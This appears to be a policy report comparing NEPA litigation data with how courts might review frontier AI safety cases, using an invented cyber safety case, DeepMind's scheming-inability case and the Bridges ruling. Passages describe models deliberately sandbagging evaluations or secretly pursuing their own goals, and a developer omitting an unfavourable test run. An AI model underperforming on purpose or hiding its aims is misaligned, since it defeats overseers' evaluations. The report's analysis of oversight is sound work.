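The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, the most cited count of NEPA cases in the US, covers 387 federal appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. The institute's later report, which includes the Smokey Project, adds trial courts and covers more than 1,400 cases. Danko and her colleagues review each year's appellate rulings. Law firms have begun to count rulings since *Seven County*, as WilmerHale does in *One Year After Seven County* (2026).

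| Study | Cases | Result for the agency | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough Institute, appeals | 387 cases, 2013–2022 | Won about 80% | 4.2 years on average from publication of the assessment to the end of the appeal |
| Breakthrough Institute, trial courts and appeals | More than 1,400 cases | 26% of rulings found a flaw and ordered a correction | Median of 1 year 7 months in court |
| Danko and colleagues | 31 appellate rulings, 2025 | Won 22, lost 3, partly won 6 | Not measured |
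| WilmerHale | Dozens of trial and appellate rulings since May 2025 | Won more than 80% | Not measured |

Campaign groups and other non-profits brought 72% of the challenges in the first of these counts, and ten organisations brought 35%. Public land management was the most common subject, at 37% of cases, and nearly half of those concerned forests. Energy projects made up 29%. Agencies won 71% of the energy cases, somewhat below their overall rate.

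The Breakthrough Institute counted the 4.2 years from when the agency published its assessment, before anyone had sued. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026), an article on the proposed reforms, misreads the figure by citing it as the delay that litigation adds to a project. The length of a lawsuit is a fair guide to the delay if a judge has stopped the project, but it may greatly overstate the delay if the developer keeps building during the case, as developers often can and as Dominion did in Virginia.

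The counts also leave out many cases. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) notes that the larger dataset misses cases that settled or did not produce a reported decision. If those cases ended sooner than the ones counted, the institute's estimates of how long lawsuits take are too high. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, which criticizes the earlier report, adds that claimants may regard a settlement as a success, so the agencies' record of wins on appeal could understate what lawsuits achieve.

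The outcome may also depend on the judge's background. The Environmental Law Institute examined 325 NEPA cases from the early 2000s and found a strong correlation between the outcome and the party of the president who nominated the judge. That finding is old, and the correlation could partly reflect which cases reached which courts.

### How common are lawsuits?

NEPA litigation can look rare or routine, depending on which decisions are counted. Claimants file just over 100 cases a year on average, while agencies take tens of thousands of actions under the act. Over one thirteen-year period, about one decision in 450 ended in court. But around 95% of decisions fall under categorical exclusions, which let agencies approve routine activities such as minor repairs without a detailed study.

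Large projects face a much higher risk of being sued. Of the major transport and energy projects that needed a full EIS and completed their federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018, 28% faced a lawsuit before development began. For solar energy projects, the figure was nearly two-thirds. *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023) quotes the researchers who produced these numbers, who object to dividing the number of lawsuits by all NEPA decisions because the result is not very informative about infrastructure. Their objection is reasonable for a company planning a power line, but the lower rate across all decisions is better for judging how much litigation the act causes across the government.

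### What has changed since Seven County?

Agencies have usually won on appeal since May 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County* to defer to them. Danko and her colleagues counted 31 appellate rulings from 2025, 12 of them after *Seven County*. Agencies won 11 of those 12 outright and the other in part, compared with 11 outright wins in the 19 earlier rulings. The difference is large, but the numbers are small, and the two groups of cases involved different projects.

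WilmerHale's figure of more than 80% is similar to the rate from before *Seven County*, but the two aren't directly comparable because the firm included trial courts. Even a stable rate could mean that judges have become more lenient, if claimants are dropping their weaker cases and agencies are writing shorter assessments, since both changes would otherwise lower the agencies' win rate.

*Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that courts had vacated only three agency actions between *Seven County* and March 2026. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on permits, finds that courts have tended to remand decisions without vacating them when the error was limited and vacatur would have had severe consequences. The firm suggests that reaching milestones such as the start of construction can strengthen a project's defence.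 This gives developers a reason to build quickly, before a judge can examine the assessment.

Claimants still win when an agency leaves out basic facts. In two logging cases, the Forest Service had not decided where dozens of miles of roads would go when it concluded that its plans would not significantly affect grizzly bears. Judges in another case found maps and plans too vague for the public to comment on properly. Bloomberg Government reports that lawsuits do not appear to have slowed and that claimants are now looking for such omissions instead of disputing an agency's methods.

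These rulings can't yet show whether weaker review has made assessments worse, because nearly all concern assessments that agencies wrote under earlier rules, when they expected closer scrutiny. In *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026) note that courts now defer to agencies' shorter environmental assessments as well as to full impact statements, so the effect could eventually reach many smaller projects.

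### Better assessments or longer ones?

Justice Kavanaugh claimed in *Seven County* that intrusive rulings had caused "litigation-averse agencies" to take more time and write longer statements (Mondaq's *How Much Deference to Agency NEPA Decisions After Seven County* quotes the passage). The mechanism he had in mind is plausible, since an official may lose in court for leaving out a study but faces no penalty for adding an unnecessary one.

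Under federal rules from 1978, an environmental impact statement was normally supposed to have fewer than 150 pages. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that final statements published from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. It is unclear from these figures how much of the extra length came from fear of lawsuits. Over the same decades, projects became more complex, scientific methods improved, and Congress passed other environmental laws that agencies often dealt with in the same document.

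Over the thirteen-year period mentioned earlier, agencies that spent longer on an EIS were also less likely to be sued over it, which is some evidence that careful work helps. The extra time may have produced better analysis, let officials negotiate with opponents, or simply discouraged opponents by making the statement look harder to attack. A longer document could reduce lawsuits in any of these ways without predicting the environmental effects more accurately.

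To separate quality from length, researchers would need to compare statements' predictions with what later happened, across offices that faced different litigation risks. None of the counts above makes this comparison. *Seven County* weakened judicial review of agencies in 2025, which gives researchers a chance to make it, but recent projects will need to operate for several years before anyone can check the forecasts.

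### Delay, cost and deterrence

Critics of the current system have good evidence that lawsuits can take years and that agencies usually win. IFP adds that the uncertainty raises borrowing costs and discourages investors. It cites the Cardinal-Hickory Creek power line, which was intended to connect 161 renewable energy projects to the grid. Judges halted the line twice in five years even though it had a full EIS. Examples like this show that the burden of litigation can be heavy, but they don't establish the average burden, and projects that companies never proposed for fear of a lawsuit are hard to count.

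The threat of court review can improve a project even if the agency wins or is never sued. The critics' weaker claim, that lawsuits achieve little because agencies win about 80% of them, doesn't account for this effect. Suppose an agency's lawyers warn that a court will reject its study of a wetland, so the agency repeats the study and moves the road. The figures omit this improvement if nobody sues, and record only an unsuccessful lawsuit if opponents sue anyway and lose.

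Defenders rely on this deterrent effect, but they can't measure it with win rates either. Belgium's second reactor extension is good evidence that a judgment can change an authority's procedure. Defenders also make the larger claim that such procedures regularly produce less harmful projects. To support it, they need a count of projects that authorities redesigned or dropped because they expected a challenge.

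Congress has been considering limiting the remedies. The SPEED Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 221 votes to 196 in December 2025, would forbid courts to vacate an approval or issue an injunction because of a NEPA violation. A court could only return the decision to the agency, which would have 180 days to correct the error while the project continued. The bill had not advanced in the Senate by March 2026.

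Critics of the bill say that agencies would then have little reason to comply. Their argument is strong where an agency did no assessment. In 2025 a trial judge preliminarily found that the government had paved 20 acres inside a protected wetland in Florida for an immigration detention centre without any NEPA review. An appeals court later suspended her order against the centre. Under the SPEED Act, even if the claimants had won a final judgment, they could have obtained only a study of land that was already paved.

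IFP considers less drastic options. Congress could make remand without vacatur the usual remedy and reserve cancellation for exceptional cases, or require claimants to show that the error probably changed the agency's decision. It could also let a developer continue the project while the agency corrects the assessment, provided the developer posts a bond large enough to repair any environmental damage the new assessment reveals. A bond would work best for damage that money can repair, such as that from a badly placed access road, but would be little use if the project destroyed the only habitat of a rare species.

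## Could courts review a safety case in the same way?

A judge could find many of the same defects in a safety case as in an environmental assessment, because judges mostly look for skipped steps, missing evidence and unanswered objections. She would need expert help to decide whether the developer's tests had revealed everything the model can do, which many safety cases depend on. She would also need legal grounds to review the safety case. Courts can review an environmental assessment because a statute requires it and a public authority relies on it, and neither is normally true of a safety case.

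### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. For frontier AI, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. Their template has these parts:

- The top claim is the conclusion, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if released.
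- Sub-claims are narrower statements that together support the top claim. The lowest ones are specific enough to test, such as a maximum score on a set of hacking exercises.
- The argument explains why the sub-claims are enough, for example why failing an exercise means that the model would also fail in a real attack.
- The evidence consists of test results, expert opinions and records of how the developer did the tests.
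- Assumptions are conditions that must hold for the argument to work, such as that the exercises resemble real attacks.
- "Defeaters" are known reasons why the argument might fail. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly.

A safety case also has a scope. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, and must write a new case once the model's capabilities exceed that allowance.

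The cyber template uses an inability argument, meaning that the model couldn't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. Once a model has crossed the threshold, the developer can't use this argument and must instead argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will reliably behave well.

In a safety case, the developer assumes the system is unsafe and has to show otherwise. US environmental law requires less, because an agency may approve a harmful project once it has properly described the harm. The developer's stronger claim gives critics more to challenge, but a judge who had to decide whether a model was safe enough would be judging the merits, which courts try to avoid.

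### How a safety case compares with an EIA

| Feature | Environmental impact assessment | Frontier AI safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | A statute requires one before an authority approves certain projects | No US, EU or UK statute requires a full one, though signatories of the EU code put similar reasoning in a Model Report |
| Content standard | The law lists what to cover, and courts have interpreted it for decades | The developer chooses its thresholds and methods |
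| Public record | The report, the comments and the decision are mostly public | The public usually gets a summary or a redacted version |
| Deciding authority | A public body | The developer |
| Time before the decision | Often months or years, with at least 30 days for comments in the EU | Sometimes only weeks, with no comment period |
| Reversibility | The authority can stop the work but may be unable to restore the site | The developer can quickly withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall an open one |

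The lack of a public decision-maker is the biggest obstacle to judicial review. Buhl and colleagues point out that nuclear, offshore petrochemical and rail regulators, by contrast, must approve a safety case before they license the facility. If a legislature required the same for frontier models, a court could review the regulator's approval much as it reviews a permit for a quarry.

Outsiders might still struggle to tell whether the regulator had done its job, because safety cases are long, technical and often partly secret. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators explain individual decisions and publish guidance on how they review safety cases. A court could then check whether the regulator had followed its own guidance.

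The missing content standard is harder to supply. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Goemans and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, avoid such numbers because nobody can yet calculate them reliably. They instead use the word "unacceptable", which they admit leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A judge would find either standard hard to apply, but could more easily enforce specific duties, such as running certain tests and reporting every result.

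A court might find it easier to stop a hosted model than a half-built power station, since Anthropic took only 90 minutes to suspend two models in June 2026. The judge would still have to consider the disruption to customers. No order could recall an open model, and Goemans and colleagues say the safety case for one needs more foresight.

### An invented safety case

The following example is invented. A developer plans to release a hosted model. Under its safety framework, it must add stronger safeguards if the model matches apprentice security testers, who solve 40% of the exercises, at either finding weaknesses in software or exploiting them. The framework also requires the developer to test the version it will release, and to see whether the model can carry out a complete attack from start to finish. The safety case reads:

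> Top claim: The model does not enable people without security training to attack a water company's computers as effectively as an apprentice could.  
> Sub-claim 1: The model is worse than an apprentice at finding weaknesses. It solved 18 of 60 exercises (30%).  
> Sub-claim 2: The model is worse than an apprentice at exploiting weaknesses. It solved 10 of 50 exercises (20%).  
> Sub-claim 3: Our tests brought out the model's full ability. We gave it a web browser and coding tools, allowed one hour per exercise, and revised our instructions until the scores stopped rising.  
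> Argument: An attacker must find a weakness and then exploit it, so a model that is poor at both offers little help.  
> Assumption: The exercises resemble attacks on real companies.

A judge who had this document, the framework, the test logs and the developer's letters to an outside evaluator could find four defects without deciding any scientific question.

A step is missing, because the developer never tested a complete attack. The developer also broke its framework by releasing a version of the model it had never tested. The logs show that it tested the model on 3 March and trained it further until 20 March. To find this breach, the judge only has to compare dates, as the Kenyan tribunal did in *Save Lamu*. A breach is harder to establish if the framework is ambiguous, as OpenAI said its own was in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

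The developer left out a second run, in which it allowed three hours per exercise and the model solved 27 of 60 (45%), which is above the threshold. It may have had a good reason to prefer the one-hour run, but it didn't explain its choice. In *Baltimore Gas*, the court deferred to the regulator partly because the regulator had disclosed its uncertainty, and this developer could not claim deference on that ground.

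It also left an objection unanswered. The outside evaluator had written that the test software crashed during ten of the 60 exercises in the one-hour run, and that the developer had counted these as failures by the model. The developer thanked the evaluator but made no changes. Without those ten exercises, the model's score is 18 out of 50, or 36%.

The judge would then have to decide whether these defects matter. The crashes alone might not matter, because 36% is still below 40%. The omitted run clearly could, because a score of 45% would have triggered stronger safeguards. Nobody knows how the model would have done in a complete attack. Under the *Altrip* ruling, a claimant in the EU would not have to prove that the missing test would have changed the decision, but a claimant in the United States probably would.

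All of this depends on access to the developer's records. A reader with only the framework and the safety case could spot the missing attack test, but not the omitted run, the crashes or the additional training.

### Where a judge would need experts

Sub-claim 3 is the hardest to review. Goemans and colleagues describe two ways a test can understate what a model can do. The evaluators may not try hard enough, since better instructions, better tools and extra training on relevant examples can all raise a score dramatically. The model may also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but that judgement now needs new evidence.

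The invented developer did not train the model on examples of successful hacking. Whether that is a serious gap depends on how much the training would have helped the model and whether an attacker without security skills could do that training. Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer can test less thoroughly if it is worried only about unskilled attackers. The judge couldn't resolve this from the file, but she could ask whether the developer had considered the training and given a reason for skipping it.

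She would need similar help with the statistics. An expert would have to say whether the 60 exercises are a fair sample of the work involved in finding weaknesses. If they are, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% score runs from about 20% to 43%, so the model's true ability could be above the threshold. Once the judge understood the interval, she could see for herself that the developer had not mentioned it.

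### What outsiders found in a real safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. To do so, the model would have to understand its own situation and be as good as the most skilled humans at hiding what it does. The company's tests suggest that it lacks at least one of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined the safety case with little help from the company.

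The reviewers found several gaps that a judge could have found too. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the document. The company also did not make clear whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research. For one important premise, that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, the company cited "threat modelling and examples" but provided neither.

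Other criticisms required technical judgement. The reviewers thought the test results gave only weak support for the claim that the model would lack these abilities in actual use. They also offered two counterexamples to the premise about oversight, in which software errors caused damage without anyone having to hide anything. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

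The CrowdStrike example is a good challenge to the premise as Google DeepMind worded it. The Knight Capital example is weaker, because the reviewers defined severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion and Knight Capital lost less than that. A court could require the developer to respond to both examples without deciding who was right.

This review shows what critics can find when they set out to show that a model is unsafe to deploy. The reviewers held the document to the standard for a deployment decision, though it may only have been research, and they say its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. The work took six people about four person-months. A court could wait that long after a release, but a developer planning to release a model within weeks would not.

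Court review could also reward good paperwork more than good engineering. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already wanted to do. They criticize AI safety cases for mostly justifying a finished model at release. In aviation, by contrast, engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not only because it didn't crash in tests. If the law required a safety case only at release, judges might end up reviewing a document that the developer wrote after it had all but decided to release the model. If developers had to keep records from the start of training, they would find it harder to hide this.

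### Bridges: a court reviews the assessment of an AI system

The Court of Appeal in London has already found a risk assessment for an AI system deficient. South Wales Police used cameras and software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges sought judicial review after he was present in areas the cameras covered, on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018.

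The police had written a data protection impact assessment, a study of how using personal data could affect people's rights, which UK law requires before high-risk processing begins. The lower court had found that the documents just about passed, according to Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020).

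The court's main objection was that the police's policies gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The scanning therefore breached the right to respect for private life. The police had written the assessment on the mistaken legal view that there was no breach, so they had failed to assess the resulting risks properly or say how they would reduce them. The judges rejected some other criticisms of the assessment. The police had, for example, openly said that they meant to process as many faces as possible.

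The court's ruling on discrimination is closer to a review of safety tests. British public bodies must consider how their policies could affect people of different races and sexes. An expert for Bridges said that facial recognition software can be biased. An employee of the supplier replied that the company had trained its software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnicities, but would not release the details because they were commercially sensitive. The judges refused to choose between the two witnesses. They held that the supplier's secrecy might be understandable but did not excuse the police, who had broken the law by never trying to find out whether this software was biased.

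The judges also noticed a gap in the statistics. A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. His figures covered only people who had triggered an alert, and the police had deleted the data on nearly everyone else. Without knowing how many men, women and members of each ethnic group had passed the cameras, nobody could tell whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Judges with no special training can follow that reasoning, and they could apply it to a safety case that reported how many times a model failed but not how many attempts it made.

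The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully but did not order them to stop using the technology. Both sides had agreed that a declaration was a sufficient remedy.

The parallel with frontier AI is limited because the duty to consider discrimination applies to public authorities, such as the police, and not to a developer releasing its own product. *Bridges* would be more useful against a police force or government department that adopted a frontier model. That body could not excuse its own failure to check for bias by saying that the developer had refused to share its test data. Even then, the claimant could not use this duty to contest the developer's evidence on weapons or loss of control.

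The judges wrote that good procedures tend to produce better decisions and that they make public authorities accountable whatever the outcome. This reason for reviewing procedure applies equally well to AI.

### Letting a few people read the secret parts

Someone outside the company would have to read the test logs to discover the 45% result in the invented example. A lawsuit can make that possible. In the latest attempt, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits sue five frontier developers to block their development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. But a court may not want to share hacking exercises with everyone involved in a case.

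The simplest solution is for the judge to read the document in private. She could check whether a redacted passage matched the developer's description of it, or whether a required test was missing. But the claimant, who wouldn't see the document, couldn't correct the developer's explanation of it. A US federal judge can appoint an independent expert, and an English court can appoint an assessor to advise it, which would help with matters such as questions about the three-hour run.

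Judges are often uneasy about evidence that only one side has seen. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the US government gave the Supreme Court classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read. The justices declined to consider it and decided the case on the public record.

A court can instead let a security-cleared lawyer read the secret material. Under the UK's Justice and Security Act 2013, this lawyer, called a special advocate, can represent the interests of a claimant who has to leave the room. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate normally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the claimant. Courts can use this procedure only for material whose disclosure would damage national security. For trade secrets, English judges can use a confidentiality ring, which allows only named lawyers and experts to see a document.

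In some cases, US courts have let lawyers for Guantánamo Bay detainees read classified evidence if they had security clearance, but the lawyers could not share it with their clients.

In the invented case, a special advocate would probably notice that the developer had omitted the second run. But she might not know whether three hours per exercise was a realistic test, and she could not freely ask the campaign group's expert. A confidentiality ring, or a protective order like those in US nuclear hearings, would let that expert read the logs as well.

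### Confidential audits with public conclusions

Auditors can examine a company before anyone sues it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, then publish their conclusions. The auditors could interview staff and see training records, records of management decisions and parts of the model's inner workings.

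They argue that public transparency can't create justified trust by itself. Some details should stay secret, and many need an expert to interpret them. Published results often don't show the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Companies may also use their most dangerous models only internally, where outsiders can't test them. The invented safety case supports this argument, because every figure in it is accurate but a reader still couldn't learn about the 45% run.

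The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest, which matches the best current practice, is the recommended starting point for all frontier developers. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they might miss a test log it didn't hand over. The companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the next level, where auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

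Some of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work from it. That is a reason to examine the details carefully, but their point about missing information doesn't depend on who makes it.

The strongest objection is that an audit gives the public a verdict it can't check. If the auditor writes that the model is "acceptably safe", readers must trust the auditor instead of the developer, and the developer may be paying for the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. They also want new ways to pay auditors and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Such a body could remove a bad auditor's accreditation, but the public would have to trust it too, and might discover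 a mistake only after an accident.

Other industries accept this compromise. Investors rely on financial audits without seeing the company's invoices, although they can later judge the accounts by whether the company pays its debts. A safety audit is harder to check this way. If a model never contributes to a catastrophe, the auditor may have been right, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model.

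The proposal would let the auditor and the company publish a summarised or redacted report covering the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. How much this helps depends on what they leave in. In the invented case, the auditor could reveal that the model had scored 45% in an unreported run, that the threshold was 40%, and that the developer had not tested the final version. None of these facts would help an attacker. A law could require auditors to publish such facts with their opinion, and to say whether the developer had answered each serious objection. A judge could then check whether the auditor had done so, even if she could not repeat the tests. Under the Illinois audit law, the developer could try to redact these findings.
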